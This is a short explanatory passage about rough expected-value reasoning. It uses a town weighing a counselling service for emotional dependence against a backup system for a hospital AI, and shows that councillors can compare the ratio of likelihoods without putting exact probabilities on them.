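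However, the estimate can be quite rough. Suppose a town can afford either a counselling service, which would save €2 million if emotional dependence became a serious local problem, or a hospital backup system, which would save €10 million if the hospital's AI failed. If these are the only benefits, counselling is the better choice only if serious dependence is more than five times as likely as the hospital failure. Council members may be able to agree on whether that is plausible even if none of them would put a number on either probability.
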